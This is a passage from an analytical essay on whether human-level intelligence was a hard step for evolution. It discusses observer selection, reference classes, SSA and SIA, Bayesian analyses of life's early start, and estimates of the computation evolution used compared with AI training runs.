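Shulman's explanation is that other primates can't hold on to what they learn. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, and capuchin monkeys smash open clams with rocks. A useful trick may spread through a group, but the animals rarely teach it, so it's easily lost. Human groups can also lose skills if they're too small. Shulman's example is Tasmania, where a small, isolated population gave up some of its fishing techniques, although archaeologists dispute whether its size was the reason.

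A small difference in copying can matter. Suppose each individual who knows a skill passes it on to an average of *R* individuals in the next generation. If *R* is 0.9, the number who know the skill will fall to 12% of its starting level after 20 generations. If *R* is 1.1, it will grow nearly sevenfold. A species just below *R* = 1 therefore keeps losing what it discovers, while one just above it can accumulate knowledge. Once knowledge accumulates, better learners benefit more, and the benefits of bigger brains outweigh their drawbacks. A slight biological difference could therefore lead to a very large difference in results.

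This supports Sutton's view that the human addition was small, but evolution may still have been very unlikely to make it. The forum post *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* treats the start of cultural evolution as possibly the most important event since the origin of life, and argues that its cause is unclear. Monkeys already have a good deal of machinery that might help them copy one another. In two regions of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. So the missing ingredient may have been something like a short piece of code, which a species either has or lacks, rather than a greater capacity to copy. One example is the trick of combining symbols into sentences.

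Neanderthals may be only weak evidence that a large brain isn't enough. Their brains were about as large as ours and their technology changed very slowly, but so did that of the first *Homo sapiens*. One commenter on the post claims that Neanderthal stone tools did not improve at all in 500,000 years. That's an exaggeration, since Neanderthals adopted new ways of shaping stone and made glue from birch bark.

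The evidence for what came afterwards is better. Another commenter notes that farming began independently in six places. Several societies also invented writing separately. These people were all one species, and a warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age probably helped them all start farming. Even so, another hard step between language and cities is unlikely. Any hard step from apes to civilisation probably came before modern humans spread around the world.

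### Being the only one

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver thinks human-level intelligence is an accident of one lineage. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), he criticises what he calls the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, the idea that there is a general niche for intelligence, which some other species would fill if we did not.

Its supporters point to the fossil record. Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilisations, told Lineweaver that brains had steadily become more capable across all kinds of animals. Lineweaver replies that people chose to chart brain size because humans are extreme in that trait. As an illustration, he charts the relative size of noses over the past 200 million years. The chart rises to a peak in elephants, but nobody concludes that evolution tends towards larger noses. Most lineages that split from ours kept brains of about the same relative size.

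Birds, dolphins, and the group that contains hoofed mammals and carnivores are exceptions, because their brains did grow after the split. Lineweaver attributes this growth to the long history they shared with us, which gave them similar genes and similar ways of modifying a head. He also doubts that a large brain leads to technology, because dolphins had very large brains by about 20 million years ago and have never built a radio telescope. He accepts that dolphins may be unable or unwilling to build one because they live underwater and have no hands.

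Lineweaver's criticism of the supposed trend is convincing, but his argument from uniqueness is weaker. He argues that our closest relatives are all on Earth, so if none of them has human-like intelligence, aliens are even less likely to have it. He repeats the point in Inference, where he calls the existence of only one such species "strong evidence" against finding human-like intelligence elsewhere. But there are only a few species of great ape, while there may be an enormous number of planets with life, so a trait that is unlikely to evolve in any one lineage could still appear on many of those planets.

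Any trait is also unique just after it first evolves. For roughly 100 million years, until pterosaurs appeared, insects were the only animals that could fly, but that did not mean flight could evolve only in insects. *Homo sapiens* is perhaps 300,000 years old. Even if evolution produced a new technological species every 10 million years on average, the chance of a second one appearing in 300,000 years would be only 3%.

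A technological species may well stop other technological species from evolving, unlike flying insects, which did not stop pterosaurs and birds from evolving. This is a stronger form of incumbency than the one among microbes. People have taken over most habitable land, and hunting probably helped to wipe out many large mammals. Neanderthals disappeared within some tens of thousands of years of our ancestors' main spread from Africa, though researchers disagree about the cause and the two groups also interbred. There are now over eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, so we will probably never learn whether chimpanzees could have evolved human-level intelligence in another five million years.

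Incumbency also makes the absence of earlier civilisations weak evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve. If dinosaurs had founded a civilisation 80 million years ago, humans would probably not exist. The first technological species on any planet will find no predecessor, however easy the step was.

But we still have to explain why the first technological species took so long to evolve. Animals with brains have existed for more than 500 million years. If they took an average of 50 million years to produce a technological species, the chance of waiting at least 500 million years for the first one would be e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Animals with brains therefore don't evolve human-level intelligence quickly. This does not show that it was a hard step, because an expected wait of 500 million years would be shorter than the time available.

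### The six million years since chimpanzees

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, and brains in our lineage have roughly tripled in size since then. Shulman and Bostrom infer that this period contained at most one hard step. This inference is sound in the hard-steps model. In the earlier example with five hard steps, the chance that any of the first four happened in the last six million years is about 0.5%. The inference would be weaker if catastrophes or dead ends can make hard steps cluster.

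The six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees don't rule out a hard step. Some people infer that they do, because six million years is far too short a wait for one. But the wait for the final hard step began when it first became possible, which may have been long before that separation. Similarly, a woman who plays the lottery every week for thirty years may finally win with a ticket she bought that morning, but the few hours between buying the ticket and winning don't make winning easy. Observers would have appeared soon after the step was complete, so a hard final step would look recent to the species that completed it.

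We measure the step from our split with chimpanzees and bonobos because they are our closest living relatives, not because the date of the split has any special connection with the step. If Neanderthals had survived, we would measure from a split well under a million years ago, and the step would seem even quicker, though it would have been no easier.

A better version of the timing argument starts from when the final step became possible. The table assumes that animals have another billion years on Earth and, as before, that an easy step has a generous 63% chance of success by now.

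| When the final step became possible | Chance that a hard step would be complete by now | How much this favours an easy step |
|---|---|---|
| Early animals with brains, 540 Ma | 35% | about 2 times |
| Early mammals, 100 Ma | 9% | about 7 times |
| Early apes, 25 Ma | 2.4% | about 26 times |
| The split from chimpanzees, 6 Ma | 0.6% | about 106 times |

The last two rows would be substantial evidence that the step was easy if we knew that one of them was the right starting point. If apes were the only animals that could have taken the step, human-level intelligence evolved quickly once they existed, and Earth probably had time for many more ape-like species that might have taken it.

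But those rows start after evolution had produced hands, long childhoods and a brain that could grow efficiently, so they leave out any difficulty in producing that combination. Premise 3 starts from a squirrel and has to include that difficulty, and only the first two rows start early enough to do so. They favour an easy path from squirrel to human by a factor of two to seven, which is too little to persuade anyone who had good reason to think the path was hard.

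## Choosing a reference class when there is one history

To turn a factor of two or seven into a probability, we need a starting estimate of how hard the path from squirrel to human was. If we base that estimate on frequencies, it depends almost entirely on which reference class we choose.

### Venn, Reichenbach and Hájek

The logician John Venn gave an example of the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both figures could be accurate, but the first is a reason for him to stay at home and the second is a reason to go.

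The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as a long-run frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, this would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. If nobody kept records of them, a doctor can't use the rule to choose between the two broader classes, since neither contains the other. A doctor could also narrow the class too far. Once it is defined by Smith's age, address and date of sailing, he is its only member, and any frequency in it can only be 0% or 100%.

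The narrowest reference class for Earth is planets with exactly its history, and even the much broader class of planets with life has only one known member.

Treating probability as a degree of belief doesn't remove the difficulty, as Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), because we would still have to decide which facts our beliefs should follow. He thinks some versions of this view avoid it, but only by placing so few limits on belief that they don't explain why probabilities are a good guide to action. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that the real question is what ought to constrain a degree of belief.

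Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as relative to a class. A claim about Smith's chance of benefiting is then incomplete until we add "as an English person" or "as a tuberculosis patient". This explains how both of Venn's figures can be right, but Smith still doesn't know which to act on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when someone estimates many individual probabilities at once, although they can't solve it for a single individual. An insurer can check which grouping of customers best predicted their claims, but we can't check a grouping of planets this way because we have only one Earth.

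### Five ways to count

People who argue about the evolution of intelligence use at least five reference classes, often without saying so. The table uses the earlier figure of roughly 35 animal phyla and counts six groups with complex brains: apes, dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots and octopuses. The last row uses the eight major transitions that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed in 1995.

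| Class | Members | Frequency it suggests | Are the members independent? | Are they free of observer selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planets with life | 1 | 100% evolved human-level intelligence | Only one member | No |
| Spans of 600 million years on Earth | 7 | 14% produced human-level intelligence | No, each began with what earlier spans had evolved | No, one of them had to produce us |
| Animal phyla | About 35 | 3% produced human-level intelligence | Partly, but they share ancestors and compete | All except our own |
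| Lineages with complex brains | 6 | 17% reached human-level intelligence | Partly, for the same reasons | All except our own |
| Major evolutionary transitions | 8 | 25% clearly happened more than once | No, most depended on earlier ones | Only one |

The frequencies in the first four rows range from 3% to 100% for what looks like the same event. We could get almost any other figure by redrawing the boundaries, even though nothing about how intelligence evolved would change. Cutting Earth's history into spans of 100 million years instead of 600 million lowers one frequency from 14% to about 2%. Treating crows and parrots as one lineage raises another from 17% to 20%.

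Another problem is that the spans are very different from one another. An animal in the most recent span could inherit a spine, a jaw and a large forebrain, while during the first span there may have been no cells. It is therefore somewhat misleading to count the early spans as failures to produce intelligence, because the traits it builds on had not yet evolved.

The major transitions measure how often innovations of a certain kind recur, which is a different question. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry chose them because each changed how living things store or pass on information, and their list runs from the first groups of replicating molecules to human language. Six of the eight transitions seem to have happened only once. Bodies with many specialised cells evolved repeatedly, and so did colonies with sterile workers, such as those of ants and termites. These colonies are the only transition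 on the list that our ancestors didn't need. We would expect this pattern if observer selection hides hard steps in our own ancestry. But one transition outside our ancestry is very little evidence, and those that seem unique are mostly so old that other origins could have left no trace.

A frequency is informative only if the members of the class could have failed separately, and if we could have existed whether or not they did. Of these five classes, only the phyla and the lineages with complex brains come close to meeting both conditions, and only if we leave out our own. Two of the 34 other phyla have complex active bodies, and none of the five other lineages with complex brains has human-level intelligence.

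### Two rules for using our own existence

Leaving ourselves out of the count loses information if our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) give different answers about whether it is:

- **SSA:** Reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class.
- **SIA:** Given that you exist, and other things being equal, favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do.

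The reference class in SSA is a set of observers, such as all humans or all members of civilisations. SIA usually supplements SSA, and "SIA" below means the two together. People who use SIA give each hypothesis an ordinary probability, multiply it by the number of observers who would be in their situation if the hypothesis were true, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a story they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and later discover that your room number is between 1 and 10.

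| | Probability of heads before you see the number | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

Under SSA, waking up is not evidence about the coin, because everyone who exists wakes up in a room. Finding yourself in one of rooms 1 to 10 favours heads by 100 to 1, because everyone is in those rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails. Under SIA, waking up favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing a room number from 1 to 10 then cancels this exactly, because those rooms contain ten people either way.

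The 99% depends on who belongs to the reference class. If it includes only people in rooms 1 to 10, everyone in the class sees a low number however the coin landed, so under SSA the probability of heads stays at 50%. Under SIA, the choice of class makes no difference as long as it includes everyone in your situation. A larger class makes it more probable that you exist, but people in your situation are a smaller share of it, and the two effects cancel.

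### One planet in ten or one in a million

Suppose there are ten million planets with life, and human-level intelligence evolves on either one in ten of them or one in a million. Suppose also that we consider these two rates equally likely before taking our existence into account. We would then expect about a million civilisations if intelligence is common and about ten if it is rare.

| How we treat our existence | If intelligence is common | If intelligence is rare | Odds in favour of common |
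|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, with civilisations as the class: share that find intelligence on their own planet | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| SIA: number of civilisations we could belong to | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 to 1 |
| Earth as a random living planet: chance of finding intelligence on it | 10% | 0.0001% | 100,000 to 1 |

Someone who uses SSA with this class learns nothing from our existence. Someone who uses SIA, or who treats Earth as a random living planet, becomes 99.999% confident that intelligence is common. These two methods agree here only because both hypotheses have the same number of living planets. If one hypothesis also implied a thousand times as many living planets, someone using SIA would favour it by another factor of a thousand, but someone treating Earth as a random living planet would not.

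The 1 to 1 result holds only if the universe is large enough to contain observers under either hypothesis. With only a thousand living planets, the chance of any civilisation arising would be about 0.1% if intelligence were rare. Our existence would then favour the hypothesis that intelligence is common by about 1,000 to 1, even under SSA. With ten million living planets, at least one civilisation is almost certain under either hypothesis.

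SIA can outweigh almost any other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence hypothesis says that intelligence evolves on one living planet in 10^1000. They note that even if everything else we knew made this hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely as Non-hard Intelligence, a user of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

This doesn't mean SIA favours the quickest possible evolution of intelligence. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, it favours hypotheses with many observers who see what we see, and we see a civilisation that arose after about 4.5 billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much sooner, few civilisations would be as late as ours. In the one-step model with an expected wait of *b* years, the share of planets where a civilisation first appears in a particular year, *t* years after the start, is about

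(1/*b*) e^(−*t*/*b*).

This is largest when *b* equals *t*, so civilisations like ours are most numerous if the expected wait is 4.5 billion years. If it were 500 million years or 4.5 trillion years, only 0.3% as many civilisations would appear as late as ours did. A user of SIA should therefore expect intelligence to take a few billion years on a typical living planet and to appear on a good share of them. Brains would then not be an extremely hard step, whether or not they appeared quickly in the Cambrian.

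### Objections to both rules

Many people find it absurd to learn so much about biology from the fact that they exist. In Bostrom's best-known example, physicists have narrowed their theories of the universe down to two. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and a simple experiment would show which is right. A philosopher who uses SIA tells them not to run it, because the larger universe is already about a trillion times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom add that if we give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises it to 100%. A commenter on the forum post *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* replies that the mistake is to assign probabilities to infinity so casually. That may answer the infinite case, but it doesn't help with the physicists, whose universes are both finite.

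An example from Shulman's slides shows the intuition behind SIA. A radio station tosses a coin and calls one random number from the phone book if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails 100 times more likely than heads. Users of SIA treat existing much like getting the call. Their critics reply that you already had a phone, which might not have rung, whereas nobody exists beforehand to find out whether they will exist. Much of the dispute is about whether this difference matters.

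The main objection to SSA is that nobody has a good rule for choosing the reference class. In the worked case, the class contained only members of civilisations. Suppose instead that it includes all animals, and that every living planet has about the same number of them, far more than the number of people in any civilisation. The share of the class that belongs to a civilisation is then about 100,000 times larger if intelligence is common. SSA now gives the same answer as SIA, just because we decided to count all animals as observers. This is the same problem that Venn described for John Smith, with observers in place of patients.

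SSA also has strange consequences. Roughly 100 billion humans have been born so far. If the reference class is all humans who will ever live, our place among the first 100 billion is a thousand times as probable with a total of 200 billion as with a total of 200 trillion. We would then have strong evidence that humanity will end fairly soon, without knowing anything about wars, diseases or asteroids. SIA cancels this result, which is one reason some philosophers accept SIA.

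The statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006 that we drop both rules and condition on everything we know, including all our memories. The evidence is that somebody with exactly these memories exists somewhere. Any one civilisation is extremely unlikely to contain such a person, so a million civilisations are about 100,000 times as likely as ten to contain one. In the worked case, this proposal agrees with SIA without assuming it. But in a universe so large that every possible set of memories almost certainly occurs somewhere, the evidence becomes equally probable on both hypotheses and the odds return to 1 to 1. It seems odd that what we learn about evolution on Earth should depend on how far the universe extends beyond what we can see.

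Others also want to condition on all the evidence, but they ask how probable it is that a planet drawn from those with intelligent life would look like Earth. Our existence then leaves the odds even, as it does under SSA with civilisations as the class, while dates and repeated origins still count as evidence. This is a practical way to study evolution, and most of the earlier calculations in effect did the same. But it still requires choosing a class, because drawing from all planets with life instead would give odds of 100,000 to 1.

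### How far priors decide the answer

Even if we set aside the fact that we exist, the dates can only shift whatever probability we started with. Researchers have studied the size of that shift most carefully for the origin of life, where the inference has the same form as Patel's. Life appeared soon after Earth became habitable, so perhaps it starts easily.

In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011), life has a constant chance λ of starting in each billion years. Observers today can only find themselves on a planet where life started early enough for them to evolve. Suppose that life on Earth started within a time *a* after conditions allowed it, and that it had to start within a longer time *c* for us to be here now. The probability of the early date is then

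(1 − e^(−λ*a*)) / (1 − e^(−λ*c*)).

If life starts very easily, this is close to 1. If life is extremely unlikely to start, it is close to *a*/*c*, because the start was about equally likely at any time in the period allowed. The early date can therefore favour easy life over hard life by a factor of at most *c*/*a*. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, *a* is 200 million years and *c* is 3 billion, which gives a factor of 15. In one of their conservative cases, with 800 and 900 million years, the factor is only 1.1. To get a factor of 300, they had to suppose that life began within 10 million years, for which they say there is no direct evidence.

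They then combined the optimistic case with three priors. All three allow λ to be as high as 1,000 per billion years but spread the probability very differently. The table shows the probability that life takes, on average, more than a billion years to start.

| Prior | Before using the date | After using the date |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Every tenfold range of rates equally likely | 50% | about 12% |
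| Every expected wait equally likely | 99.9% | over 99% |

Someone who thinks all rates are equally likely has assumed, perhaps without realizing it, that life almost certainly starts quickly. Someone who thinks all expected waits are equally likely has assumed the opposite. The date hardly changes either view. Spiegel and Turner show that an earlier calculation by Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, which found that life is probably common, relied on a hidden prior much like the one in the first row.

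They prefer the middle row, which gives every order of magnitude equal weight, but its result depends on the lowest rate allowed. The 12% comes from a minimum of one origin per trillion years. If the minimum were low enough for life to start only about once in the observable universe, the result would rise to roughly 40%. Life's early start is some evidence that life is common, but it can't rule out that we are alone.

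Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to find a result that people with different priors could all accept. He treated both the time life takes to start and the time intelligence then takes to evolve as unknown. He compared two extremes, one in which life starts very quickly and one in which it starts extremely slowly. In both, intelligence evolves extremely slowly, which is the case where life's early start on Earth is the weakest evidence that life starts quickly.

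The central formula is simple enough to derive. Suppose that the planet allows *T* years and that the first evidence of life dates from *t* years after it became habitable. If life and intelligence are both slow, every pair of waiting times that adds up to less than *T* is about equally likely. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with area *T*²/2. The pairs that fit Earth's history fill a square with area *t*², because life started at some point in the first *t* years and the wait for intelligence is uncertain by the same amount. Their share is 2*t*²/*T*². If life starts at once, only the wait for intelligence can vary, and it fits Earth's history with probability *t*/*T*. Dividing the second probability by the first gives

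*T*/(2*t*).

This holds when the evidence of life is early enough, and a slightly longer formula covers later dates. The factor is a minimum, because it rises if intelligence can evolve faster. Kipping put *T* at 5.3 billion years. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) updated the result after a genetic study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. The table also shows what two people with different priors should conclude.

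| Earliest evidence of life | Factor in favour of a quick start | Probability of a quick start if you began at 50% | If you began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, 3.47 Ga | 2.8 | 74% | 3% |
| Layered structures built by microbes, 3.7 Ga | 3.8 | 79% | 4% |
| Carbon in an ancient crystal, 4.1 Ga (disputed) | 8.7 | 90% | 8% |
| Last common ancestor of living things, 4.2 Ga | 13 | 93% | 12% |

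The two people agree on every factor but still disagree about whether life starts quickly. Kipping's result is independent of the prior only in the sense that the evidence is equally strong for everyone. He calls a factor of 13 "strong evidence" because it passes a conventional threshold of 10, and it stays at or above 10 even if an unknown civilisation existed as early as the Cambrian. This helps with uncertainty about how long observers took to evolve but not, as Kipping acknowledges, if the new date for the common ancestor is wrong.

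The formula also applies to the first brains. If they appeared 50 million years into a window of 1.6 billion years, it gives a factor of 16, within the range of 10 to 20 found earlier. This evidence is about as strong as the best evidence on the origin of life, and it depends just as much on the prior. For the evolution of intelligence as a whole, Kipping found that the dates favour a rare event by only about 3 to 2, which is very weak evidence.

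He warns that his figures apply only to rerunning Earth's history. Other planets may lack whatever made early Earth suitable, and Spiegel and Turner add that observers are more likely to evolve on planets where life starts unusually easily. A reliable result about Earth could therefore still be too optimistic for an average planet.

### Whitmire's objection to Carter

Spiegel and Turner, like Kipping, accept that the existence of life on Earth is no evidence that life starts easily. Carter argued in 1983 that the probability of finding life on our own planet is 1 whether its origin is easy or hard. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, thinks this reasoning is a mistake about evidence we already have.

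The philosopher Clark Glymour described the general problem in 1980. Einstein's theory explained why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, a fact astronomers had already known for decades. If a known fact has a probability of 1 on every theory, this one could not have supported Einstein's, yet nearly everyone thinks it did. To avoid this problem, we have to ask how probable the fact would have been if we hadn't known it. Whitmire does the same for Earth by asking how probable life was before it began. That probability is much higher if life starts easily, so life's existence supports that hypothesis after all.

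*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts this refutation of Carter and holds that any conclusion about Earth should apply to the whole class of Earth-like planets. But Carter's argument doesn't depend on already knowing that Earth has life. Suppose a hospital publishes letters only from patients who survived an operation. A reader knows before opening a letter that its writer survived, however dangerous the operation is. The letter is new evidence, but it doesn't show how risky the operation is because of the way the hospital chose it.

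A patient's family can single out the patient before the operation, so they learn something about the operation when the patient survives. Whitmire's question would be the right one if we could single out Earth in advance in the same way. The disagreement is therefore about whether we are more like the family or the reader, and pointing out that the evidence is old doesn't resolve it. Whitmire's approach amounts to treating Earth as a random planet, which gave 100,000 to 1 in the worked case.

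He also assumes that the relevant timescales are statistically independent, and calls this assumption crucial. Carter makes a similar assumption in his argument about intelligence. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) reports an objection by the astrophysicist Mario Livio, who thinks the build-up of oxygen could link the time evolution takes to the lifetime of the star. If so, neither Carter nor Whitmire can assume that a close match between those two times would be a coincidence.

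### What the animal period can be a sample of

The last 600 million years are most useful for questions about lineages that already had neurons. Those lineages are numerous and most of them are outside our ancestry, so observer selection hardly affects such questions. We can ask how often they evolved flexible learning, and use octopuses and crows as evidence. We can also ask which ways of life tend to go with large brains. For example, we can test whether long childhoods or complex societies matter by comparing thousands of bird species, as long as we account for the resemblance between close relatives.

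Even a high success rate among animal lineages can't show how often planets get that far, because all these lineages shared an ancestor and a planet. We also can't use the animal period to estimate the chance that a planet with microbes will ever have animals, because the period begins after animals evolved. Both questions require a reference class of planets, and Earth is still our only example.

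The period is almost as little help in estimating the difficulty of the last step, from animal-level to human-level intelligence. Our own lineage is no evidence about the odds unless we adopt SIA or treat Earth as a random planet. None of the other five lineages with complex brains reached human level. If each had the same independent chance of doing so by now, there would be a 5% probability that all five would fail even if that chance were 45%. Their failure is therefore good evidence only against the view that such lineages reach human level about half the time or more.

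## From what was hard for evolution to what is hard for engineers

Premise 4 is that what was easy for evolution is not very hard for engineers. People made this inference long before Patel did. Moravec wrote in 1976, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, that evolution had produced several intelligent species under severe constraints, which should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared these species with birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavy objects could fly before anyone had built an aeroplane. Chalmers argued in 2010 that because evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

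Brains show that a physical object can think, just as birds show that something heavier than air can fly. It is much less certain that engineers will build a thinking machine before long. Birds had been flying for more than 100 million years when the Wright brothers took off in 1903, and nobody could have predicted that date by studying birds.

### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. Both versions assume that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, which the earlier premises were meant to establish.

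Patel's reasoning is closest to what Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from problem difficulty. If a blind search found a program for intelligence, such programs can't be extremely rare or well hidden, so engineers should be able to find one too, by whatever method they like. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this last step depends on how good engineers are at solving problems, and that the evidence for that skill has to come from outside biology. The argument also risks being circular. People with enough faith in engineers don't need it, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

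The inference from evolution to engineering also fails as a general rule. Nearly every animal can heal a wound and grow from a single cell, yet engineers have not built a car or a computer that does either. Animals inherited these abilities from cells that already grew and repaired themselves, whereas engineers have to start with metal and silicon. Similarly, most of what intelligence requires could already have evolved by the time there were neurons.

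The other version is the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that generate many candidate designs, test them, keep the best and make small random changes to produce the next generation. If computers soon become fast enough to run as much selection as it took to produce humans, engineers could produce intelligence by the same method without understanding how it works. This version relies less on engineers' ability but requires much more computing power.

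### Brooks on what took so long

Both versions treat intelligence as a single problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks divided it in two and drew nearly the opposite lesson from Patel's. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he noted that about three billion years passed between the first cells and the first fish, but mammals came only about 300 million years after fish, humans in the last few million years, and writing in the last 5,000. He concluded that the hard part was moving around in a changing world and sensing enough of it to survive and reproduce, and that language, reasoning and expert knowledge were "all rather simple" once animals could do this.

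Patel and Brooks disagree partly because they count from different starting points. Patel counts from when there were already oxygen and complex cells and finds that brains evolved quickly, while Brooks counts from the first cell and finds that animals evolved slowly. But for most of Brooks's three billion years, the only organisms were microbes and other simple life. Much of that time may have gone into chemistry and the slow build-up of oxygen, which an engineer with cameras and electric motors can skip.

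A fairer comparison would begin with the first animals that had muscles, about 566 million years ago. Getting from them to apes still took far longer than getting from apes to people. The difference is even larger if we count neurons as well as years. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at any one time have about 10^25 neurons in total, while all the humans alive at any one time before farming had fewer than 10^18. Even if our lineage had had 10^18 neurons for the whole six million years since it split from chimpanzees, it would account for less than a billionth of all the neural activity in the past billion years.

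If the last step did not depend on unusual luck, evolution found it with a tiny share of the total search. That would support Brooks, and also Sutton's view that language is a small addition to what a squirrel has. But with luck, a hard step can also happen quickly and in a small population, and observers would then mistake it for an easy one.

Brooks rejected a rival reading, in which symbols were the key invention. On that reading, evolution sped up once animals could represent things with symbols, so engineers could start there and skip the rest. He rejected it because robots that planned with symbols performed worse than robots built around sensing and reacting. Two of his own robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars that avoided obstacles and followed moving objects, and their entire control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. These robots were good evidence about how to build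 robots in 1990, but they don't show which part of intelligence was hardest to evolve.

### Counting evolution's computations

The argument from evolutionary algorithms can be tested with numbers. Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, which make up most of the animal life on land. They multiply 10^19 insects by the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly to get 10^24 neurons, then multiply by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10^25. This estimate is deliberately high, because most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons.

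They then suppose that a computer simulates these 10^25 neurons over a billion years of evolution and finishes in one year. It has to run a billion times faster than life, so the rate it needs is

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × operations per neuron per second.

The last number depends on how much detail the simulation needs. The table gives the product of their inputs, with each rate converted to a yearly total by multiplying it by 3.2 × 10^7, the number of seconds in a year.

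| How the simulation treats neurons | Operations per neuron per second | Rate needed to finish in a year (operations per second) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons modelled together | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic behaviour in each part of the cell | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

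Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. Their upper figure matches the table, but their inputs give 10^34 at the lower end, a thousand times more than they state. The correction makes such a simulation seem further away. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, the K computer's successors would reach about 10^31 after a century, just enough for the published lower figure but a thousand times too slow for the corrected one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a century would not be enough, which fits the corrected figure better.

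Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, she assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time since the first neurons, and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. Her median total was about 10^41 operations, which is equivalent to each animal performing about 3,000 operations per second for a billion years. For a common laboratory nematode, which has 302 neurons, that is about ten operations per neuron per second.

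Cotra's total is therefore close to the lowest figures in the table, which are for a simulation that models neurons in groups. The agreement makes an arithmetic error less likely, but it doesn't independently confirm either estimate, because both multiply a rough count of animals by a rough guess about neurons.

Developers of AI systems have used far less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, a large language model Google released in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The K computer would have needed about eight years to perform that many. Later models have used more, but even a training run a thousand times larger than PaLM's would use only one forty-trillionth of Cotra's total for evolution.

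### Luck and waste

These totals measure what evolution did on one planet where it succeeded. If success was lucky, an engineer who repeated the process once would probably fail. Suppose one step after the first neurons would take a trillion years on average. A simulation of a billion years of evolution would then get past it in only about one run in a thousand, and the expected total would rise from 10^41 to about 10^44 operations. The fact that our ancestors passed such a step doesn't rule it out, because of the observation selection effect.

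Luck before the first neurons would not raise the total, since the engineer starts from neurons. The repeated origins of clever brains therefore matter more here than for estimating how common intelligence is on other planets. They suggest that evolution did not need much luck to get from early nervous systems to crows, even if a planet rarely gets as far as neurons. Shulman and Bostrom mention a possible exception. The computer scientist Eric Baum argued that some developments relevant to AI came before neurons, because the way genomes are organised already made evolutionary search more effective. An engineer might then have to find a good way to encode designs before the simulation could make progress.

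The amount of computation also depends on the simulated world. Simulating a physically realistic one could take far more computation than simulating the neurons, whereas evolution took place in the real world and needed no simulation. Using robots in the real world would avoid this computation, but the robots would have to live in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think it could take them millions of years to repeat important stages of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to do better with an artificial environment that tests reasoning directly. AI programs already learn in very simple worlds, such as games and theorem-proving.

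Evolution's wastefulness shifts the estimates in the other direction. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and much of it acts on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Mutations also recur after killing their carriers countless times. An animal that learns a little better may die by accident before it reproduces, and the improvement is then lost. An engineer could select for problem-solving alone, test each candidate on gradually harder problems and stop testing obvious failures.

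Shulman and Bostrom think these savings could amount to many orders of magnitude, mentioning 5, 10 or 25, but can't say how many. The table applies each of these figures to Cotra's total.

| Assumption | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Evolution as it happened (Cotra's median) | 10^41 |
| Engineers save 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 |
| Engineers save 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 |
| Engineers save 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 |
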